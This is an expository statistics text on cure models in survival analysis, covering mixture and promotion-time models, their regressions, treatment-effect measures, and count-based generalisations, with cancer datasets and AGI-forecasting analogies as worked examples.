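The breast cancer data that Amico and Van Keilegom use are a favourable case because the plateau near 60% is about 7.6 years long. Wang and colleagues published the data in 2005. The patients were treated between 1980 and 1995 and were aged 26 to 83, with a median of 52. *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017) analyses the same patients and counts 107 relapses. Of the 179 censored patients, 158 left observation after the last relapse and 21 before it. Dividing 179 by the total of 286 patients would give 63% without a relapse. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a little lower because it allows for the chance that some of those 21 relapsed later.

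Amico and Van Keilegom call this "a perfect example of survival data with a cure fraction". But the longest follow-up is about 14 years, well short of the 26 that Tai and colleagues called for. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Tai and colleagues studied deaths, and a distant metastasis usually comes some years before a death from breast cancer. Even so, the plateau may be somewhat higher than π.

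We can estimate roughly how much higher. If the 158 patients left observation evenly over the plateau, they contributed about 600 patient-years without a metastasis. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, we would expect three metastases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A constant risk much above 0.5% a year is therefore unlikely. This calculation slightly favors a low risk, because the plateau by definition begins after the last metastasis, which tends to make the risk look lower than it is. If a risk of 0.5% a year continued for another 20 years, the curve would fall from 60% to about 54%.

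## Separating whether an event happens from when

The mixture model fitted to the ten invented patients gave every patient the same chance of never relapsing and the same distribution of waiting times. Real patients differ in age, tumour and treatment, and any of these may affect whether the disease returns, when it returns, or both. A mixture cure model can separate the two effects because it has a regression for each.

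### Two regressions in one model

The regression for incidence is usually logistic. It makes the log odds of being susceptible a weighted sum of the covariates x₁, x₂ and so on:

log[(1 − π)/π] = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

If γ₁ is 0.69, one more unit of x₁ doubles the odds that the event will ever happen. The regression for latency describes susceptible units only. In its most common form, each covariate multiplies their hazard by a constant factor:

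h_u(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …),

where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, that of a susceptible unit whose covariates are all zero. The z's may be the same covariates as the x's or different ones. A covariate that appears in both regressions has two coefficients, and nothing ties one to the other.

Neither Boag nor Berkson and Gage used covariates. Farewell (1977) added them to the incidence in *Model for a Binary Variable with Time-Censored Observations*. He wanted to know what determines whether a person ever develops a particular disease, when many people leave the study before anyone can tell. He combined a logistic regression for whether the disease occurs with an exponential distribution for when. In 1982 he used a Weibull distribution for the latency and let covariates affect it as well.

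A wrong choice of latency distribution can distort both regressions, because the estimate of π depends on how many events that distribution places after the end of follow-up. In 1992 Kuk and Chen therefore replaced the Weibull with the Cox model, which leaves the shape of h₀(t) open, but this made estimation harder. The ordinary Cox model is fitted using the probability, at each event, that this unit had the event rather than any other unit still at risk. This probability is the unit's hazard divided by the sum of the hazards of all units at risk. Every hazard contains the same h₀(t), which cancels, so the coefficients can be estimated without knowing it. In the mixture model, each unit's hazard also contains its probability of still being susceptible, which depends on the baseline hazard up to time t, so the baseline hazard no longer drops out of the ratio.

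Kuk and Chen got around this by simulation. Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, and Peng and Dear (2000), in *A nonparametric mixture model for cure rate estimation*, published side by side in the same journal, used the EM algorithm instead. Given the weights from the expectation step, each event contributes

exp(βzᵢ) / Σₖ wₖ exp(βzₖ),

where the sum runs over the units still at risk and wₖ is the probability that unit k is susceptible. With every weight equal to 1 this is the ordinary Cox formula. A patient who is probably cured adds little to the denominator.

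Leaving the baseline unspecified can make estimation unreliable. Sy and Taylor found that the likelihood was sometimes badly behaved unless they imposed the zero-tail constraint. In their simulations with 50 or 100 units, heavy censoring also made the calculated variances of the incidence coefficients much smaller than the actual spread of the estimates. Lu (2007), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the proportional hazards cure model*, later proved that the maximum likelihood estimates approach the true values as the sample grows and become as precise as an unspecified baseline allows. This large-sample result assumes the model is correct.

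### Dose, duration and age in tonsil cancer

Sy and Taylor applied the model to 672 patients who received radiation therapy for tonsil cancer at nine institutions between 1976 and 1985. The event was recurrence at the original site, which 206 patients had. Sy and Taylor expected treatment to mainly affect incidence, since a patient is cured if the radiation kills every cancer cell. They thought that age, if it mattered at all, would affect latency, because it might influence how fast surviving cells grow.

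The estimates were consistent with this. Each extra gray of radiation lowered the odds of recurrence by about 7%, and each ten days added to the length of treatment raised them by about 59%. Neither had a detectable effect on when recurrences happened. Each additional decade of age reduced the hazard among susceptible patients by about 26%, so older patients relapsed later. They may also have relapsed slightly more often, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

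An ordinary Cox model fitted to the same data showed clear effects of dose and duration but not of age. If older patients relapse later but somewhat more often, their survival curve starts above that of younger patients and ends below it, and a single hazard ratio averages out the two differences. However, the finding about timing is not entirely secure. The last three recurrences came 4.9, 5.1 and 8.2 years after treatment, and the last one alone caused a large jump in the fitted curve for 80-year-olds.

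Amico and Van Keilegom fitted the same kind of model to the 286 breast cancer patients, with four covariates in both regressions. Age and menopause affected whether a metastasis occurred. The odds fell by about 4% with each year of age and were 2.2 times as high after menopause, although the menopause effect was significant only at the 10% level. Women past menopause are older, so the two estimates need to be read together. Under the fitted model, a postmenopausal woman has almost the same odds as a premenopausal woman twenty years younger.

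Tumour size and oestrogen receptors affected when metastases occurred in susceptible patients. Oestrogen receptors are proteins through which the hormone can stimulate tumour growth, and 209 of the 286 patients had tumours with them. Among susceptible patients, the hazard was lower by a factor of 2.8 if the tumour had the receptors. If the latency is exponential, these patients need 2.8 times as much follow-up before the same share of their metastases has occurred. A plateau long enough to establish cure in the other patients may therefore still include susceptible patients with receptor-positive tumours, whom the model would count as cured.

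### A drug that cures and a drug that delays

Delaying relapse and preventing it can look the same for a long time. Suppose the untreated group is the earlier example, with π = 0.2 and a constant hazard of 10% a year for susceptible patients. A curative drug raises π to 0.4 but does nothing for patients who still relapse. A delaying drug leaves π at 0.2 but lowers the hazard of susceptible patients to 7% a year. The table gives the percentage of patients without a relapse and, for each drug, the ratio of the population hazard to that of untreated patients.

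| Years | Untreated | Curative drug | Delaying drug | Hazard ratio, curative | Hazard ratio, delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 49.4% | 62.1% | 59.7% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 30.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 21.5% | 41.1% | 24.9% | 0.39 | 2.01 |
| ∞ | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0.375 | no limit |

The curves for the two drugs stay within half a percentage point of each other for the first five years. If a trial gave each drug to 500 patients and followed all of them, the expected number of relapses after five years would be 118 in each group. After ten years the expected counts would be 190 and 201, a difference smaller than the 15 or so that chance alone typically produces. After twenty years they would be 259 and 301, which is a clear difference. Exact relapse dates would help somewhat, but only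 if the analyst knew the shape of the latency.

The table also shows why the population does not have proportional hazards even when the susceptible patients do. Since each group's hazard is that of its susceptible patients times their remaining share, the ratio between two groups is

(hazard ratio among susceptible patients) × (ratio of the susceptible shares).

The first factor is constant, but the second changes as susceptible patients relapse and leave the group. With the curative drug, the ratio starts at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, the ratio of the initial susceptible shares. It falls to 0.375, the ratio of the odds of being susceptible, which are 1.5 with the drug and 4 without it.

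With the delaying drug, the hazard ratio rises above 1 shortly after year 20 and eventually grows without limit. This is because by year 40 most of the susceptible patients in the untreated group have already relapsed, while more of those in the treated group have yet to. The drug has not become harmful, since nobody relapses sooner than they would have without it.

A single hazard ratio for either drug is an average over the trial's follow-up. It depends on how long the trial lasted and when patients left, so two accurate trials of the same drug can report different effects.

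Amico and Van Keilegom's simulation, in which 32% of units never had the event, shows the same mixing of effects. The coefficients they chose determine the direction of the Cox model's errors. One covariate mainly affected whether the event happened, with a coefficient of 2 for incidence and 0.5 for latency. The Cox model's single coefficient for it absorbed part of the effect on incidence and came out above 0.5. The other covariate mainly affected when the event happened, with a coefficient of 0.5 for incidence and 1 for latency. Units with high values of it had the event sooner, so the high-value units still waiting were increasingly ones that would never have it, and the Cox estimate came out below 1.

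The Cox coefficients are wrong only as estimates of the latency coefficients. They can still be useful as a summary of the whole population over the study period. The conditions also strongly favoured the cure model. About 34% of the units were censored, and only about 2% were susceptible units whose event went unobserved. With so few of these units, it is easy to separate whether an event happens from when it happens.

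### Competing definitions of the treatment effect

If hazards are not proportional, a single hazard ratio cannot describe a drug's effect. A mixture cure model gives two numbers, an odds ratio for cure and a hazard ratio among susceptible patients, and one may indicate benefit while the other indicates harm.

The hazard ratio among susceptible patients has another problem if the drug cures anyone, because it then compares different kinds of patients. Suppose that out of 100 untreated patients, 20 never relapse, 40 have fast tumours that return after 5 years on average, and 40 have slow ones that return after 15. Those who relapse do so after 10 years on average. A drug that cures 20 of the patients with slow tumours lowers this average to 8.3 years, even though nobody relapses sooner. If it cured patients with fast tumours instead, it would seem to delay relapse in the rest.

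Li, Li and Chen (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inference of A Unified Estimand under Survival Models with Cure Fraction* that the estimates of the two effects also affect each other. The more censored patients the model counts as cured by the drug, the weaker the drug's estimated effect on timing, and vice versa. They therefore want one number that has the same meaning whichever model produces it.

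One candidate is the restricted mean, the average time without a relapse during a fixed period. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the end of that period. Li and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the length of the period. Their own proposal takes a treated patient with waiting time T₁ and an untreated one with waiting time T₀, and defines

Δ = P(T₁ > T₀) − P(T₀ > T₁).

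Two patients who both never relapse count as a tie. If susceptible patients have a constant hazard ratio r and there are no other covariates, the mixture model gives

Δ = π₁ − π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where π₁ and π₀ are the never-occurring fractions with and without the drug. The first part, π₁ − π₀, is the effect on whether. The rest is the effect on when, which counts only if both patients are susceptible.

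| Measure | Curative drug | Delaying drug |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for cure | 2.67 | 1 |
| Hazard ratio among susceptible patients | 1 | 0.70 |
| Extra relapse-free time in the first 5 years | 0.21 years | 0.23 years |
| Extra relapse-free time in the first 40 years | 6.0 years | 2.9 years |
| Δ | 0.20 | 0.11 |

By the restricted mean, the delaying drug is slightly better over five years, but the curative drug's benefit is about twice as large over forty. Δ always uses the entire future, so it ranks the curative drug higher, but this makes it depend on the part of the curve beyond the end of follow-up. It also ignores how much longer a patient goes without a relapse, so an extra week counts the same as an extra thirty years.

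Li and colleagues incorrectly describe Δ as the proportion of patients who live longer because of the treatment. Δ compares two different patients. If the delaying drug multiplies every susceptible patient's waiting time by 1.43, it helps 80% of patients and harms none, but Δ is only 0.11.

The measures were tested on 284 patients from a trial of high-dose interferon against melanoma, a skin cancer. The event was relapse or death, so "cured" patients here are long-term survivors. In the mixture model, interferon raised the odds of cure by an estimated factor of about 1.8. The estimated hazard ratio among uncured patients was 0.90, but the data were also compatible with no effect on timing. Δ was 0.11, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.005 to 0.23.

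Interferon's estimated effect on the restricted mean depended on the period considered. Up to 1.24 years, the median time to relapse, interferon added 0.15 years, with a p-value of 0.006. (The paper says months, evidently by mistake.) Up to 9.63 years, the time of the last observed event, it added nothing. This is odd, because the treated patients had a longer median time to relapse and a higher estimated chance of cure, so a gain should have accumulated. The tail of the curve, where few patients remain, may be responsible.

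Li and colleagues consider Δ robust because three models gave similar values. The ordinary Cox model gave 0.178 and a promotion-time model, a cure model in which the whole population has proportional hazards, gave 0.185. The mixture model's value is also positive, but about 40% lower. Part of the gap arises because they mistakenly use (1 − r)/(1 + r) for the promotion-time model, a formula they derived for survival curves that fall to zero. If both curves have plateaus, pairs in which neither patient relapses are ties, and the formula must be multiplied by 1 − π₁π₀. With plateaus of 40% and 30%, for example, 0.185 would become 0.163.

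In their simulations with 200 patients in each group, if a treatment affected both whether the event happened and when, tests based on Δ detected it more often than tests of either effect alone. If it affected only the timing, tests based on Δ detected it just 60–70% as often as tests of the hazard ratio among uncured patients. Combining the effects makes sense when the question is whether a drug works at all, but a patient choosing between the two drugs in the table would want to know them separately.

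### Bans, shortages and moratoria

The same distinction applies to a milestone such as AGI. A permanent ban on its development would affect whether it arrives, and a shortage of chips would affect when. Suppose a forecaster starts with the beliefs in the untreated column of the first table in this section: a 20% credence that AGI never arrives and, if it can arrive, a hazard of 10% a year. News that makes a permanent ban more likely might raise the 20% to 40%, while news of a lasting chip shortage might instead lower the hazard to 7%. Either change lowers the probability of AGI within five years from 31% to 24%, so a five-year forecast alone doesn't show which change the forecaster made. The probability within forty years is 59% after the news about the ban and 75% after the news about chips.

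A permanent ban on AGI changes only whether AGI arrives, not when, if governments either adopt it at the outset or never do. A ban that could come at any time also changes the timing, for the same reason that curing patients with slow tumours did. If the hazard of AGI is 10% a year and that of a ban is 5%, the ban comes first with probability one third. If AGI does arrive, the mean waiting time is 6.7 years instead of 10, because a ban is more likely to prevent a late arrival than an early one. A forecaster who reports the mean conditional on arrival will therefore give a shorter timeline when a ban becomes more likely.

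A long moratorium could change when AGI arrives or whether it does. If it lasts exactly twenty years and research then resumes as before, the moratorium by itself delays every arrival date by twenty years and leaves π unchanged. But the delay, like slower growth in chips and research staff, gives a catastrophe or a permanent ban more time to come first. With the same hazards as in that case, 0.5% a year for such an event and 10% a year for AGI when research is allowed, the probability that AGI never arrives rises from 4.8% to 13.8%.

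Governments may also renew a moratorium. Suppose they review it every ten years. If the chance that they lift it is 25% at every review, it is certain to end eventually and is only a delay. If that chance is 50% at the first review and halves each time, as the institutions enforcing the moratorium become entrenched, there is a 29% probability that it never ends. The probability that the moratorium is still in force after forty years is 32% in the first case and 31% in the second. After a hundred years, the probabilities are 6% and 29%.

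## Promotion-time models with a bounded cumulative hazard

The mixture cure model divides patients into those who will relapse and those who will not, but it does not explain why a patient is in either group. In the promotion-time model, a patient relapses if treatment leaves alive at least one cancer cell that can grow into a new tumour. Each of these cells is a latent cause, an unobserved source of the event with its own waiting time. Yakovlev and Tsodikov published the model in 1996, after earlier work by Yakovlev on how long tumours stay hidden, and Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha developed it further in 1999.

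### From surviving cells to a survival curve

Let N be the number of such cells in a patient. The model assumes that N has a Poisson distribution with mean θ, so that

P(N = k) = θ^k exp(−θ) / k!

A Poisson distribution is a natural choice for N, the number of tumour cells that survive treatment, if the tumour contains a very large number of cells and each has a very small, independent chance of surviving. Each surviving cell takes a random time, its promotion time, to grow into a detectable tumour. These times are independent of each other and of N, and all have the same distribution function F(t). The patient relapses at the shortest promotion time.

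A patient with k surviving cells is free of relapse at time t if none of the k has yet grown into a tumour, which has probability (1 − F(t))^k. Averaging over the possible values of k yields

S(t) = Σₖ exp(−θ) [θ(1 − F(t))]^k / k! = exp(−θ) × exp(θ(1 − F(t))) = exp(−θF(t)).

The middle step uses the power series for the exponential function. A shorter derivation uses the fact that each cell has grown by time t with probability F(t). The number of grown cells is therefore Poisson with mean θF(t), and S(t) is the probability that this number is zero.

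As t grows, F(t) goes to 1 and S(t) goes to π = exp(−θ), the probability that no cell survived. If the event never occurs in 20% of patients, then θ = log 5, a mean of about 1.61 surviving cells per patient. With that mean, 20% of patients have no surviving cell, 32% have one, 26% have two and 22% have three or more.

The cumulative hazard is θF(t), which levels off at θ, and the hazard is θf(t), where f(t) is the density of the promotion times. A patient who has not relapsed by time t has on average θ(1 − F(t)) cells still to grow, so the probability of never relapsing is exp(−θ(1 − F(t))). If promotion times are exponential with a mean of 10 years and θ is 1.61, a patient who reaches year 10 without a relapse has 0.59 remaining cells on average and a 55% chance of never relapsing. That chance was 40% in the mixture example, which had the same π and an exponential latency with the same mean.

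Zhao and Kızılaslan (2024), in *A note on promotion time cure models with a new biological consideration*, let a tumour contain several types of cell, each with its own distribution of promotion times. If the number of surviving cells of each type is Poisson, so is the total, and the survival function is still exp(−θF(t)), but F(t) is now an average of the separate distributions, weighted by each type's share of the cells. The population hazard can therefore have several peaks. In their simulations with three cell types, the estimated effects of cell-specific covariates on promotion times were about a quarter too small, and raising the sample from 200 to 1,000 patients did not reduce the error. Zhao and Kızılaslan nevertheless describe these estimates as close to the true values.

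### One coefficient moves both whether and when

Covariates usually enter through the expected number of cells:

log θ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The hazards of two patients are then θ₁f(t) and θ₀f(t), and their ratio is θ₁/θ₀ at every time t, so the population has proportional hazards even though some patients never relapse. The ratio stays constant, unlike in the mixture model, because the number of cells is Poisson, which makes the number that would grow before t independent of the number that would grow after t. A patient who has not relapsed by t had no cells that would grow before t, but this does not change the expected number that would grow later. The expected numbers of remaining cells in the two patients therefore keep the ratio θ₁/θ₀ while neither has relapsed.

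Conversely, any proportional-hazards model with a positive π is a promotion-time model, whether or not the event has a cellular cause. If two groups have proportional hazards and some patients never relapse, their cumulative hazards are bounded, and dividing each by its limit gives the same F(t).

Doubling the expected number of cells from 1.61 to 3.22 squares the survival probability at each time, so π falls from 0.20 to 0.20² = 0.04. The table shows the effect, again with exponential promotion times averaging 10 years.

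| Years | Relapse-free, θ = 1.61 | Relapse-free, θ = 3.22 | Susceptible patients still relapse-free, θ = 1.61 | Susceptible patients still relapse-free, θ = 3.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 55.8% | 68.4% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 53.1% | 28.2% | 41.4% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 24.9% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| ∞ | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The median waiting time among patients who relapse falls from 3.8 to 2.3 years, although each cell grows as slowly as before. Susceptible patients now have 3.4 surviving cells on average instead of 2.0, and the first cell to cause a relapse tends to do so sooner when there are more cells.

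A larger θ always makes relapse more common and, among susceptible patients, earlier. As θ shrinks towards zero, nearly every susceptible patient has just one cell, and the conditional median approaches 6.9 years, the median of a single promotion time. As θ grows, the conditional median falls towards zero. A covariate that acts only on θ therefore cannot make relapse later without also making it rarer. In the tonsil cancer data, older patients relapsed later and, if anything, slightly more often, which a single coefficient on θ cannot represent.

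### The latency the model implies

Like every survival curve with a plateau, exp(−θF(t)) is also a mixture:

S(t) = exp(−θ) + (1 − exp(−θ)) S_u(t), with

S_u(t) = [exp(−θF(t)) − exp(−θ)] / [1 − exp(−θ)].

The incidence and the latency share the parameter θ. Dividing the population hazard by the share of susceptible patients among those still waiting produces the hazard of the susceptible patients:

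h_u(t) = θf(t) / [1 − exp(−θ(1 − F(t)))].

With θ = 1.61 this hazard starts at 20% a year and falls towards 10%. A susceptible patient starts with about two cells that could cause a relapse, but a susceptible patient who has not relapsed after many years almost certainly has only one. With θ = 3.22 the hazard starts at 34% and falls towards the same 10%.

The hazard ratio between the two groups' susceptible patients therefore starts at 1.67 and moves towards 1, while the ratio for the whole population stays at 2. In the usual mixture cure model, by contrast, hazards are proportional among susceptible patients but not in the whole population. When there are covariates, one can distinguish the two models by checking whether the population hazard ratio changes over time, although a reliable check needs a good number of late events.

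### The case against two-component mixtures

Tsodikov and colleagues list several advantages of a bounded cumulative hazard over the two-component mixture. The bounded model extends proportional hazards regression naturally, its parameters have a biological meaning in some settings, and its structure suits methods that leave part of the model unspecified.

A last, practical advantage of the promotion-time model over the mixture model is that an unspecified baseline hazard cancels from Cox's formula, provided covariates act only on θ. Ordinary Cox regression then estimates the coefficients even when the level of the plateau is unknown. An assumption about the tail is needed only to estimate that level. Tsodikov's method for an unspecified F(t) makes F reach 1 at the last observed event, which Amico and Van Keilegom liken to the zero-tail constraint in the mixture model. Like that constraint,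 the method can overestimate π.

Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha had made a similar case in 1999, adding that the mixture model is harder to combine with vague prior distributions.

Peng and Xu weakened the biological argument in 2012 by pointing out that it also produces the mixture model if each patient has either no surviving cell or exactly one. If the probability of having one cell is 1 − π, the survival function is π + (1 − π)(1 − F(t)), which is the mixture model with latency 1 − F(t). The two models differ in the assumed distribution of the number of surviving cells, which nobody can count. For some cancers a Poisson number may well be more realistic than at most one, but Amico and Van Keilegom think that both versions oversimplify how tumours grow.

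### Outside oncology

Most events have no obvious counterpart to surviving cells. Lambert and Bremhorst (2018), in *Estimation and identification issues in the promotion time cure model*, consider the biological explanation unnecessary. Like Milienos, they derive the formula from a bounded cumulative hazard alone, and demographers have used the formula on that basis.

This defence makes the model applicable anywhere, but the parameters lose their biological meaning. Without the interpretation in terms of cells, θ is just −log π, and F(t) is the fraction of the lifetime hazard that has accumulated by time t. There is also no longer any particular reason to expect a covariate to affect θ but not F(t).

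Some other settings do have latent causes. Zhao and Kızılaslan compare the model to a machine with a random number of parts in series, which fails as soon as one part does. A forecaster might similarly suppose that an unknown number of approaches to AGI are workable and that the first to mature brings it about. Evidence for more such approaches would make AGI both more likely and earlier, just as a larger θ does. Other news fits the model badly. A permanent ban that governments adopt either at the outset or never changes only whether AGI arrives, but if the forecaster represents it by lowering θ until π rises from 20% to 40%, the formula also raises the conditional median from 3.8 to 4.9 years. A shortage of chips would violate the model's assumption that the approaches have independent waiting times, because it would slow all of them at once.

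### Separating the two effects

Amico and Van Keilegom think the main argument for the mixture model is the need to separate a covariate's effect on whether the event occurs from its effect on when it occurs. They fitted both models to the 286 breast cancer patients, with the same four covariates. In the mixture model, age and menopause affected whether a metastasis occurred, while tumour size and oestrogen receptors affected when it occurred. The promotion-time model has a single coefficient for each covariate, and only those for age and, at the 10% level, menopause were significant.

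Tumour size and the receptors are therefore no longer predictors. Because the promotion-time model has only one coefficient for menopause, it also implies that women past menopause have metastases earlier as well as more often. The data provide little support for earlier metastasis, since menopause had no significant effect on timing in the mixture model.

One response is to let covariates act on F(t) as well. Lambert and Bremhorst use

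S(t) = exp(−θ(x) F(t | z)), with F(t | z) = 1 − (1 − F₀(t))^exp(γz),

where F₀(t) is the baseline distribution of promotion times and γ is the effect of a covariate z on the speed at which each cell grows. This extended model no longer has proportional hazards, so it loses one of the advantages for which Tsodikov and colleagues recommend the approach.

The promotion-time model only partly separates effects on the cured fraction π from effects on timing. Since π depends on θ alone, a covariate that acts only on F(t) changes only timing, but one that acts on θ changes both. Suppose a drug raises π from 20% to 40% and leaves the relapse times of the remaining patients unchanged. Lowering θ from 1.61 to 0.92 gives the right π but delays their median relapse from 3.8 to 4.9 years. To cancel that delay, cells would have to grow about 29% faster. The fitted model would then describe a drug that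 kills some cells and speeds up the others, although the drug only cured more patients. The cells might behave that way, but we can't tell from relapse times.

### What short follow-up can identify

The extended model has a further difficulty if observation ends early. As Lambert and Bremhorst show, while F₀(t) is small, F(t | z) is approximately exp(γz)F₀(t). For a covariate x that affects both parts, with coefficient β in θ and γ in F, the cumulative hazard is then approximately

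H(t) ≈ exp(β₀ + (β + γ)x) F₀(t).

Early data therefore determine the sum β + γ but not β and γ separately. They also do not determine β₀, and hence π, because a larger θ with slower cells produces the same early curve as a smaller θ with faster ones.

In the earlier example, doubling the number of cells and doubling their speed have almost the same effect at first. After one year, 26.4% of patients have relapsed with twice as many cells and 25.3% with cells that grow twice as fast. With 500 patients in each group, that is 132 relapses against 127, and either count would vary by about 10 by chance alone. After five years the figures are 72% and 64%, and eventually they reach 96% and 80%.

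Lambert and Bremhorst simulated this problem with 300 or 500 patients, 20% of them cured on average, and a covariate that affected both θ and F(t). When follow-up was long enough for 99.95% of baseline promotion times to have passed, the estimates were nearly unbiased. Simulations with follow-ups that covered 94% and 71% of these times confirmed the loss of information that the formula predicts. They recommend estimating the average of β and γ, and half their difference, instead of β and γ themselves. The data determine the average early in follow-up, and an analyst can then see how little information they contain about the difference.

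According to their formula, a covariate known to affect only θ or only F(t) poses no such problem, because its coefficient is then the entire sum. But this knowledge has to come from outside the data. Their method also needs a time after which a patient without a relapse counts as cured, and their example is nine years after cancer surgery.

### Two estimates of π from the same records

Without covariates or a chosen formula for S_u(t) and F(t), the mixture cure and promotion-time models can describe the same curves, so the estimate of π for the breast cancer patients is near 60% under both. In the promotion-time model, this corresponds to an average of 0.51 surviving cells per patient, which would mean that about three quarters of the susceptible patients had only one.

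The estimates differ when an analyst chooses a formula for the waiting times and follow-up is short. For the ten invented patients used earlier to illustrate the EM algorithm, the mixture model with an exponential latency gave an estimate of 0.32 for π.

For the promotion-time model, a patient who relapses contributes θf(tᵢ)exp(−θF(tᵢ)) to the likelihood and a censored patient contributes exp(−θF(tᵢ)). For any given F, the best value of θ is

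θ = (number of relapses) / Σ F(tᵢ),

where the sum runs over all ten patients. With exponential promotion times, the likelihood is highest at a rate of 0.072 a year for each cell. The sum is then 2.98, so θ = 5/2.98 = 1.68 and π = exp(−1.68) = 0.19.

| | Mixture model | Promotion-time model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated π | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Median time to relapse among susceptible patients | 3.7 years | 5.2 years |
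| Relapse-free at 5 years | 59% | 60% |
| Relapse-free at 10 years | 43% | 42% |
| Relapse-free at 20 years | 34% | 28% |

The two fitted curves stay within little more than one percentage point of each other over the ten years of observation, and the records are only about 7% less probable under the promotion-time model. The records are also compatible with no cure. As θ grows and the cells become proportionally slower, the promotion-time model approaches a plain exponential with π = 0, under which the records are about 9% less probable than under the model's best fit.

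The estimates of π differ by 13 percentage points because the two models predict different curves after year 10. In the mixture model, each susceptible patient has a constant hazard, so relapses could have stopped only if the curve is already close to its plateau. In the promotion-time model, the hazard of susceptible patients falls as those with several cells relapse, so the model predicts more late relapses among the rest. A study would need to follow about 250 patients for the full twenty years to separate the two curves by two standard errors at year 20.

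## Models built from a random number of hidden causes

The number of latent causes, N, is at most one in the mixture cure model and Poisson in the promotion-time model. Statisticians have tried many other distributions for N, and one formula covers all of these models.

### One formula for every count

Let S₁(t) be the survival function of a single cause's waiting time and F₁(t) = 1 − S₁(t) its distribution function, the F(t) of the promotion-time model. If the waiting times are again independent and the earliest cause brings the event, the averaging step that led to the promotion-time model works for any distribution of N:

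S(t) = Σₖ P(N = k) S₁(t)^k.

The probability generating function of N is G(s) = Σₖ P(N = k) s^k, for s between 0 and 1, so

S(t) = G(S₁(t)).

As t grows, S₁(t) goes to zero and only the k = 0 term remains. The fraction of cases in which the event never occurs is therefore π = G(0) = P(N = 0), the probability that there is no cause.

If the count N is Bernoulli (0 or 1), G(s) = π + (1 − π)s, which gives the mixture model with latency S₁(t). If N is Poisson with mean θ, G(s) = exp(−θ(1 − s)), which gives the promotion-time model, exp(−θF₁(t)). *On the unification of long-term survival models* (Rodrigues, Cancho and colleagues, 2009) unified the two models in this way and proved that the population has proportional hazards if and only if N is Poisson.

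### Counts that vary more or less than a Poisson count

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, which may be too small if some patients have many surviving cells and others almost none. The negative binomial distribution adds a dispersion parameter κ. Its mean is θ, its variance is θ(1 + κθ), and

G(s) = (1 + κθ(1 − s))^(−1/κ), so that S(t) = (1 + κθF₁(t))^(−1/κ) and π = (1 + κθ)^(−1/κ).

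The negative binomial distribution becomes the Poisson as κ goes to zero, and it is the geometric distribution when κ = 1. It also arises when each patient's count is Poisson with its own mean, drawn from a gamma distribution, so the model is closely related to frailty models.

For the same mean number of causes, π can vary widely depending on the spread. With a mean of 2, π is 14% for a Poisson count, 33% for a geometric count and 52% for a negative binomial count with κ = 3. It is only 6% if there are four possible causes, each independently present with probability one half, which also gives a mean of 2.

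The spread also determines how the hazards of two groups compare over time. The negative binomial hazard is θf₁(t)/(1 + κθF₁(t)), where f₁(t) is the density of one cause's waiting time. Suppose N is geometric, with θ = 4 in the first group and θ = 8 in the second, so π is 20% in the first and 11% in the second. The ratio of the second group's hazard to the first's starts at 2 and falls to 1.11, because units with many causes have the event early and leave the second group faster.

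Rodrigues, de Castro and colleagues (2009), in *COM–Poisson cure rate survival models and an application to a cutaneous melanoma*, used a distribution that Conway and Maxwell devised in 1961 for queues:

P(N = k) = θ^k / [(k!)^ν Z(θ, ν)], with Z(θ, ν) = Σⱼ θ^j / (j!)^ν.

The exponent ν controls how strongly the formula reduces the probability of large counts. At ν = 0, with θ below 1, the count is geometric, and at ν = 1 it is Poisson. As ν grows without bound, the probability of counts above one tends to zero and the model approaches the mixture model. The survival function is S(t) = Z(θS₁(t), ν)/Z(θ, ν), and the cured fraction is π = 1/Z(θ, ν).

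### A parameter that links the two standard models

Yin and Ibrahim (2005), in *Cure rate models*, arrived at a similar family without counting anything. They applied the Box–Cox transformation, a standard way of moving smoothly between a quantity and its logarithm, to the survival function:

(S(t)^a − 1)/a = −ψF₁(t), or S(t) = (1 − aψF₁(t))^(1/a).

When a = 1, the formula is the mixture model with ψ = 1 − π. As a goes to zero, the left side becomes log S(t), giving the promotion-time model with ψ = θ. Yin and Ibrahim were mainly interested in values of a between 0 and 1.

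With a = −κ, the formula is also the negative binomial one, and de Castro, Cancho and Rodrigues (2010), in *A note on a unified approach for cure rate models*, used this link to give the transformation a probabilistic basis. But a negative binomial count has κ above zero, so a is negative and lies outside the range that interested Yin and Ibrahim. Inside that range, a count exists only when 1/a is a whole number. At a = 1/2, for example, there are two possible causes, each present with probability ψ/2. At a = 3/4, the probability of exactly three causes would have to be negative. The formula still gives a valid survival curve in such cases, but the curve cannot be interpreted as describing the earliest of several waiting times with distribution F₁(t).

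### First cause, last cause or one at random

Cooner, Banerjee and colleagues (2007), in *Flexible Cure Rate Modeling Under Latent Activation Schemes*, also considered events that do not come with the earliest cause. Under last activation, the event happens only when every cause has become active. If N = k and k is at least 1, all k are active by time t with probability F₁(t)^k. Summing over k from 1 upwards gives the probability of the event by time t, G(F₁(t)) − G(0), so

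S(t) = 1 + G(0) − G(F₁(t)).

This survival function also starts at 1 and levels off at G(0), so the activation scheme affects when the event happens but not the cure fraction π. Under random activation, one of the N causes, chosen at random, produces the event. Its waiting time has the survival function S₁(t) however many causes there are, so the result is always the mixture model π + (1 − π)S₁(t).

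In one example, the number of hidden causes has a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and each cause has an independent exponential waiting time with a mean of 10 years. Let F₁(t) be the probability that a given cause has activated by time t, and let S₁(t) = 1 − F₁(t). If the event happens when the first cause activates, the population survival function is S(t) = exp(−2F₁(t)). If it happens when the last cause activates, S(t) = 1 + exp(−2) − exp(−2S₁(t)).

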